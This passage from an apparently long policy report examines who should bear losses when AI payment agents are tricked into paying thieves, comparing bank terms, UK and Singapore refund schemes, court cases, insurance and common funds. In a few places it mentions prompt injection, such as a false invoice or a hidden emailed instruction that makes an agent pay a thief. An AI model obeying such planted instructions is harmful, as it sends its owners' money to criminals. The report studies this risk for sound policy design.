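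Regulators have reacted differently to banks' blocks on AI agents and their liability terms. Albu reported in October that regulators had privately welcomed the restrictions on access. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that they were looking more closely at the banks' liability policies. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. The two reactions are consistent because blocks can prevent theft, while liability terms only affect who bears the loss.

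Neither inquiry has established that the terms are unlawful. If regulators apply a test like the one in *Wyndham*, much will depend on whether customers could reasonably have avoided the loss. Citi can argue that it warned them not to use agents. A customer whose login leaked from a well-known company's servers could answer that she could not reasonably have prevented the leak. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect such payments to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

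### What happened with cash machines

Losses from cash machine fraud once tended to fall on banks in the United States and on customers in Britain. In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), a New York customer disputed $800 in withdrawals, and the court believed her over the bank's computer records. Federal law also put the burden of proof on American banks. British banks often told customers that the bank's systems could not be wrong, so the customer or a relative must have made the withdrawal.

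In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, found that most of the card frauds he examined exploited simple mistakes and dishonest staff, and rarely involved breaking codes. One bank printed full account numbers on its receipts. Thieves watched customers type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts and used the account numbers to copy their cards.

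In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that British banks had become careless because customers could rarely prove them wrong. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. He reported the same problem in Norway and the Netherlands, where customers also had the burden of proof.

The British approach could also lead to customers being prosecuted. John Munden, a policeman, complained to his building society, the Halifax, about six withdrawals he said he had not made. A court convicted him of attempted fraud in 1994. He won his appeal in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let a defense expert examine its systems.

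Anderson's comparison is good evidence of how a bank can become careless, but weak evidence of how much the liability rule matters. It covers only a few countries, whose banks also used different machines and networks and faced different criminals. Banks kept many of their fraud figures secret, so outsiders could not check the totals. Anderson had also worked as an expert for customers, including Munden, in disputes with British banks. His explanation still fits Shavell's theory, since a company that doesn't pay for fraud has less reason to prevent it.

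British banks ran the cash machines themselves, so they were the ones that could repair the weaknesses. A payment agent's deployer is usually the one that can repair the agent's weaknesses, so the comparison does not show that banks should pay whenever someone deceives an agent. Anderson's evidence counts most against deployers that use their terms of service to make customers pay for thefts committed through the deployers' own agents.

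It also counts against Citi's clause on leaked logins, because Citi still runs the login page and the payment checks. Banks that cover losses from stolen passwords already check which device a customer is using and how the customer types. If Citi never had to pay for losses after a customer shared a login with an agent, it would have less reason to develop similar checks to catch thieves who later use that login.

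## Sharing the loss among several parties

A theft through an agent often succeeds because several companies missed a chance to stop it. Suppose a false invoice makes the travel company's agent send $400,000 to a new payee. The travel company had set no payment cap, its bank let an unusual payment through, and another bank had opened an account for the thief. If the law makes only the travel company bear the loss, the two banks have little reason to work harder to prevent such thefts. A shared-loss scheme, which divides losses among several parties by a rule fixed in advance, can give them a reason.

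Loss-sharing schemes follow three main designs. Under a fixed split, each party pays a set share of every loss, whether or not it was careless. Under an order of responsibility, each party has a list of duties, and the first party in line that missed a duty pays. A pool collects money from many companies beforehand, as insurance premiums or contributions to a common fund, and uses it to repay victims.

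### Britain's equal split

The best-studied fixed split covers authorised push payment fraud in Britain, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. Because the victim approved the payment, the refund rules for unauthorised payments do not apply. Many large banks used to repay victims under a voluntary code. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, members repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms, excluding one bank that guaranteed refunds, repaid 17%.

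Since October 2024, UK payment providers have had to repay customers who are deceived into transferring money. The customer's provider must normally repay them within five business days, and it collects half of the sum from the provider that received the money. It may deduct up to £100 and need not repay more than £85,000 per claim. It can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, such as one who ignored a clear warning, but not if the customer's vulnerability made the deception hard to resist. The scheme covers only transfers within the UK made by individuals, very small businesses and charities.

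The main change was making the receiving provider pay half. A thief needs an account to collect the money, and previously the provider running that account generally lost nothing when stolen money passed through it.

In the first year, the value of this fraud on Faster Payments, Britain's main instant transfer system, was £73 million, or about 21%, lower than in 2023. Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%. Providers repaid the same total as before because there was less fraud, but they spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Frontier Economics therefore estimates the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year.

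The scheme applied to every provider at once, so the evaluation had no control group. Differences between providers give some evidence that liability mattered. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

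Some thieves probably switched to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims report late fell as much as the others, the scheme's net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Losses through payments to crypto exchanges, which the scheme also doesn't cover, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the scheme began.

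UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes this improvement, reporting that authorised push payment fraud rose 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Frontier Economics compared only scams that victims reported within six months, both before and after the change. That comparison is fair for scams that victims notice quickly, but it leaves out many others, such as investment scams that victims may take more than a year to notice.

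Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance data showing that authorised push payment losses were £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. The scheme was more than a year old by then, so the delay is becoming a weaker explanation for the rise. The figure includes international payments and larger companies, so it does not refute the evaluation. The evidence supports an early fall in the fraud that the scheme covers, but not a lasting fall in fraud overall.

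A theft through an agent might not qualify for the British scheme because, as Coyle points out, the scheme assumes that the criminal deceived a person. The travel company would also be too large to qualify if it had ten or more employees.

### When two companies can each take care

An equal split encourages care only if half of the saving is enough to persuade each party. Take a trading service that deploys an agent, and the exchange that carries out the agent's payments. The service can limit withdrawals at a cost of $7,000 a year. The exchange can hold payments to new addresses for $5,000 a year. The expected losses from theft depend on which of them takes its precaution:

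| Who takes care | Expected yearly loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Only the trading service | $16,000 | $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Only the exchange | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Both | $4,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |

If the trading service must pay every loss, it spends $7,000 to save $24,000. The exchange loses nothing from thefts, so it takes no precautions, and the total cost is $23,000.

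If the exchange and the service split the loss equally, both take care. When the service is already careful, the exchange's precaution cuts the loss from $16,000 to $4,000. The exchange's half of that saving is $6,000, which is more than the precaution's $5,000 cost. When the exchange is already careful, the service's precaution cuts the loss from $20,000 to $4,000. The service's half of that saving is $8,000, which is more than its $7,000 cost. Each party's precaution would save it even more if the other did nothing. The total cost, including precautions, falls to $16,000.

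If the service's cost rose to $9,000, its precaution would still be worth taking, because it would prevent $16,000 of losses. But the service itself would save only $8,000, so it would stop taking the precaution. Only the exchange would still take precautions, and the total cost would be $25,000 instead of $18,000.

A different split can sometimes fix this. If the service paid 57% of each loss and the exchange 43%, the service would save $9,120 and the exchange $5,160, just enough to persuade both. A regulator would have to know both companies' costs almost exactly to choose those shares. If the service's cost rose to $10,000, no split would work, because the service would have to bear more than 62.5% of the loss and the exchange more than 41.7%, which total more than 100%.

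A rule that charges whoever skipped required care solves the problem without such precision. Suppose the law requires both precautions. If only one party skips its precaution, that party pays the whole loss. Otherwise, they split the loss equally. If the exchange takes care, the service would pay $20,000 if it skipped its precaution and $11,000 if it took it ($9,000 for the precaution plus half of the remaining $4,000 loss). If the service takes care, the exchange would pay $16,000 if it skipped its precaution and $7,000 if it took it. Both therefore take care, and the total cost is $18,000.

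This rule can also make companies waste money if the regulator requires the wrong precaution. A service would still take a precaution that costs $17,000 and prevents only $16,000 of losses, because its total cost would be $19,000 with the precaution and $20,000 without it. A fixed split never has this effect, since no company will spend more on a precaution than its own share of the losses prevented.

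### Singapore's order of responsibility

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, assigns phishing losses according to whether the bank and the phone company met their required duties. It covers phishing in which a criminal poses as a real organization and tricks a customer into entering login details on a fake website. *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, an outline from the telecoms regulator IMDA, explains who pays. The bank pays if it missed any of its duties. If the bank met all of its duties but the phone company missed any of its own, the phone company pays. If both met all their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

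Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists the duties of banks and phone companies. Banks must block high-risk activities for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, send immediate alerts about such activities and outgoing payments, and give customers a "kill switch" to freeze their accounts. They must also watch for accounts that a thief is rapidly emptying. Phone companies must accept texts that display an organization's name only if the sender is authorized, and must scan all texts for known malicious links.

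A bank's duty to watch for emptied accounts applies when more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Banks to have real-time fraud detection from mid-2025*. The bank must block the payment until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and hold the payment for at least 24 hours. If it does neither, it must repay the victim in full. Applied to the travel company's $1 million, this rule would cover a theft of $600,000 but not one of $400,000 or a long series of $100 payments.

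Such duties are easy to check, since a bank's records show whether it sent an alert or held a payment. Nobody has to decide whether its security was reasonable in general. But a bank can perform every listed duty and still overlook an obvious danger that the list leaves out, and the customer then bears the loss.

The framework is also narrow. Goh and Tok (2024), in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, note that it excludes malware and payments that the customer authorized. The central bank's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (MAS, 2026) reports that victims made or approved the transfer themselves in 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025. At most about a fifth of cases could therefore qualify, so the framework's effect on fraud is hard to see in national figures. The framework would probably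 also exclude a payment that an agent makes to a thief using its owner's valid login.

Customers in Singapore can still bear losses caused by their own carelessness. CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (2026) reports that a tribunal considered a man grossly negligent for ignoring several warnings from his bank and left him with the loss.

### Chip cards and hacked mailboxes

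Card networks used a simpler test of care to get American shops to accept chip cards. A thief can easily copy a card's magnetic stripe but not its chip. Banks that issued cards had usually covered the losses when thieves used counterfeits in shops. From October 2015, if a thief used a counterfeit of a chip card in a shop without a chip reader, the loss moved to the shop's side of the transaction. It stayed with the issuing bank if the bank had not put a chip on the card, or if both sides had upgraded.

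Visa reported that in March 2019, counterfeit fraud at American shops that had upgraded to chip readers was 87% lower than in September 2015. The figure overstates the benefit to the whole system, because thieves could go to shops without chip readers or use stolen card numbers online, where a chip gives no protection. But it does show that a clear rule about who pays can accompany a quick change of equipment.

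Wagman recommends the chip rule as a model for agents. A similar test could use the written payment limits that business customers can already give their banks. The bank would bear the loss from a payment above the limit, and the deployer would bear the loss if it had given the bank no limit.

The card networks could impose their rule because they already set terms for both banks and shops, and a technical standard for chips existed. Agents do not yet have a comparable rule-setter or standard. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment protocols will settle liability among themselves, since each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. Regulators have begun preliminary work. CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) reports that Singapore is developing a common protocol that banks can use to verify an agent and the limits of its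 authority. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

American courts have had to allocate losses without such a standard in email fraud cases. These cases resemble the travel company's, except that the thief deceived a person. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2014), criminals broke into the email accounts of both the buyer and the seller of 12 trucks, and the buyer sent $570,000 to a false account. A federal judge in Florida put the loss on the buyer, which had received conflicting payment instructions and could have phoned the seller to ask which were right.

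In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a restaurant company wired a $63,000 settlement payment to a thief, and the former employee who was owed the money bore the loss. The employee's lawyer had learned two days earlier that someone was trying to divert the payment, and had not warned the other side. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer paid about $736,000 to a hacker who was using the other dealer's email account. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for a trial on which dealer could better have prevented the fraud, and said that the trial court could divide the loss between them.

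If a thief wrote to the travel company's agent from the real hotel's mailbox, a court might ask the same questions of the company and the hotel. This approach lets the court consider facts that no list of duties covers. However, neither side knows the answer until a judge has heard the evidence, and a trial over a $100 hotel bill would cost far more than the bill.

In the United States, the bank that received the stolen money is usually not liable for the loss. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a manufacturer had sent about $559,000 to an account whose holder's name did not match the intended payee. The Fourth Circuit held that the credit union was not liable because it did not actually know of the mismatch. In Britain, the receiving bank would owe half of the loss if a covered customer had sent the money.

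### Insurance for agents

A deployer can spread its losses over many companies by buying insurance, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to thefts through agents. Commercial crime insurance often covers "computer fraud", but courts disagree about whether that includes payments a company makes itself after receiving a thief's false message. In *Apache v. Great American Insurance* (2016), the Fifth Circuit denied coverage to an oil company that had paid thieves after receiving new bank details by email. It considered the email incidental to payments the company had authorized. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), the Second Circuit allowed a software company to recover $4.8 million after thieves sent emails that appeared to come from its president.

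A prompt injection may fit the computer fraud clause better than either of those thefts, because the false text acts on software and no employee decides anything. It may be a worse fit for the separate cover that many insurers sell for payments by deceived employees. That cover often pays at most $100,000 or $250,000, and some insurers refuse a claim if nobody phoned to verify a new account. A company whose agent changes account numbers by itself could fail that condition every time.

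Some insurers have excluded AI outright. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, though those policies rarely cover stolen money. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional and management liability policies that matters more to deployers, because it removes coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. A trading service with that exclusion would have to pay its own lawyers and any damages if customers sued over its agent.

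New insurance policies for AI began to fill part of the gap in 2025. Armilla, a Canadian company, arranged cover at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A travel company whose agent worked as well as ever but was tricked by a new kind of prompt injection might still have no claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links its cover to audits of the agent and tests against attacks. That is closer to what a company needs when its agent can make payments, if the policy covers stolen money as well as lawsuits.

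Insurance encourages care only if more careful companies pay lower premiums. The travel company's expected loss was $40,000 a year without a cap and $400 with one. If an insurer charged one and a half times the expected loss, the premium would be $60,000 without the cap and $600 with it, so the company would gladly pay $15,000 for the cap. If the insurer instead charged every travel company the same premium, the cap would save an insured company nothing.

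Losses that strike many companies at once are the hardest for an insurer to cover. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 4% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the thefts are independent, it can expect about 40 a year, and $60 million will nearly always cover them. But if a quarter of the deployers use the same model, and one bad update lets thieves rob them all in a day, the insurer owes $250 million. An insurer can limit how many customers it accepts for each model or cap its payments for a single event, though victims would not be fully compensated if their losses exceeded the cap.

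### Common funds

British companies that sell holidays with flights pay £2.50 per traveler into a common fund, the Air Travel Trust, which repays customers or helps bring them home if one of them fails. When Thomas Cook collapsed in 2019, the Civil Aviation Authority flew about 140,000 people home, and the trust refunded customers whose trips had not begun.

If a theft through an agent bankrupted a British tour operator, this fund would repay customers whether or not the operator had been negligent. It would not help if the operator survived, because the operator would still owe customers their trips. A similar fund for agents could pay victims of theft directly. A flat charge would be a weakness, because careful companies would subsidize careless ones. An operator with an uncapped agent pays the same £2.50 as one that phones every new hotel. A fund could instead charge according to the balance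 each agent can reach, and recover its payments from a deployer that had skipped basic precautions.

### Careless customers, false claims and delay

People who expect others to cover their losses may take less care, a problem called moral hazard. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that providers rejected only 3% of claims because of customers' carelessness in the first 18 months of Britain's refund scheme. It found no sign that people had become much less cautious. But providers told Frontier Economics that carelessness was hard to prove, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the scheme, so most could not have become less careful because of it.

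Customers of a payment agent would probably know more, especially if the deployer advertised its refunds. If a trader's agent held $45,000 more than it needed, a £100 deduction from any refund would hardly persuade the trader to move the surplus out of the agent's reach. A better deduction would grow with the unnecessary risk. For example, the scheme could repay all losses up to the balance the deployer recommends and 80% of any loss above it.

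Fraudulent claims are another danger. A dishonest customer could email a hidden instruction to his own agent, let it pay an accomplice and then ask for a refund. British providers rejected only 0.5% of claims by value on the grounds that the customer had invented the fraud, though some suspected more invented claims than they could prove. Inventing a fraud could be easier with an agent, since the customer does not have to lie convincingly about a phone call or a romance. But the agent's logs preserve the instruction, and several refunds for messages from one source would stand out.

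Administering the British scheme costs providers about £13 million to £14 million a year, according to Frontier Economics. The regulator reports repayments of £249.6 million in the year to March 2026, so administration costs about five pence for every pound repaid. Providers spent the other £31 million to £42 million of added costs on detecting and preventing fraud, which is what making them pay was meant to encourage.

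The scheme's clearest advantage over a lawsuit is speed. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that providers closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. Patco, the builder that thieves robbed in May 2009, waited more than three years for an appeals court to rule against its bank. Quick payment leaves less time to investigate, but the sending provider can repay the customer first and argue with the receiving provider afterward.

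A fixed rule does not guarantee equal treatment. Frontier Economics found that providers repaid between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses. This was partly because they kept different records and had different shares of claims outside the scheme, but also because they judged customers' care differently. One provider rejected more than a quarter of claims for carelessness, while others rejected none. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on clearer guidance in December 2026 and make a decision in May 2027 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

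British banks also object that they alone pay. Business Quarter reports that 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks. A scheme for agents that divided losses only between payment providers, leaving out the deployer, would face the same objection.

### Crypto payments without a receiving bank

The British split between sending and receiving banks cannot work for a crypto transfer to a thief's own wallet, because no receiving institution exists to pay half. If the thief later moves the tokens to an exchange, the exchange could take the receiving bank's place, but only for tokens it accepted after it could have recognized them as stolen. Otherwise it would pay for thefts it had no chance to notice.

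An order of responsibility carries over better because each duty can apply before the transfer. The deployer could be required to limit the agent's withdrawals, and the company that holds the signing key could be required to check those limits and delay unusual transfers. Singapore's 24-hour hold would suit a wallet if it exempted ordinary trades. MAS and IMDA's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Infocomm Media Development Authority Of Singapore Announce* (2024) accepts some inconvenience for bank customers who make large payments, but without that exemption the hold would inconvenience traders more.

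Quick repayment is possible only if someone has already set money aside. The exchange Binance has put part of its trading fees into a reserve since 2018. When thieves stole 7,000 bitcoin, worth about $40 million, in May 2019, Binance covered the loss from that reserve, so its customers did not have to wait for the police to find the thieves.

Bitfinex had no such reserve when thieves took almost 120,000 bitcoin, worth about $72 million, in August 2016. The exchange cut all its customers' balances by about 36%, including those the thieves had not touched, and gave customers a token for each dollar they lost. It had redeemed the tokens by April 2017, but the price of bitcoin had nearly doubled by then, so customers who had held bitcoin could no longer buy back all the coins they had lost with the dollars they were repaid. A loss-sharing scheme for crypto therefore has to state in advance whether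 it repays the stolen cryptocurrency or its value on the day of the theft.

False claims are harder to detect in crypto than at a bank. A public ledger shows that tokens left a customer's wallet, but not whether the new wallet belongs to a thief or to the same customer. A fund could limit false claims by covering only wallets whose owners have proved their identity and whose deployer keeps records of the agent's instructions. Someone who runs an open-source agent with a private key on a home computer has no deployer or payment provider to share the loss with, and can share it only by buying insurance or joining a fund before the theft.
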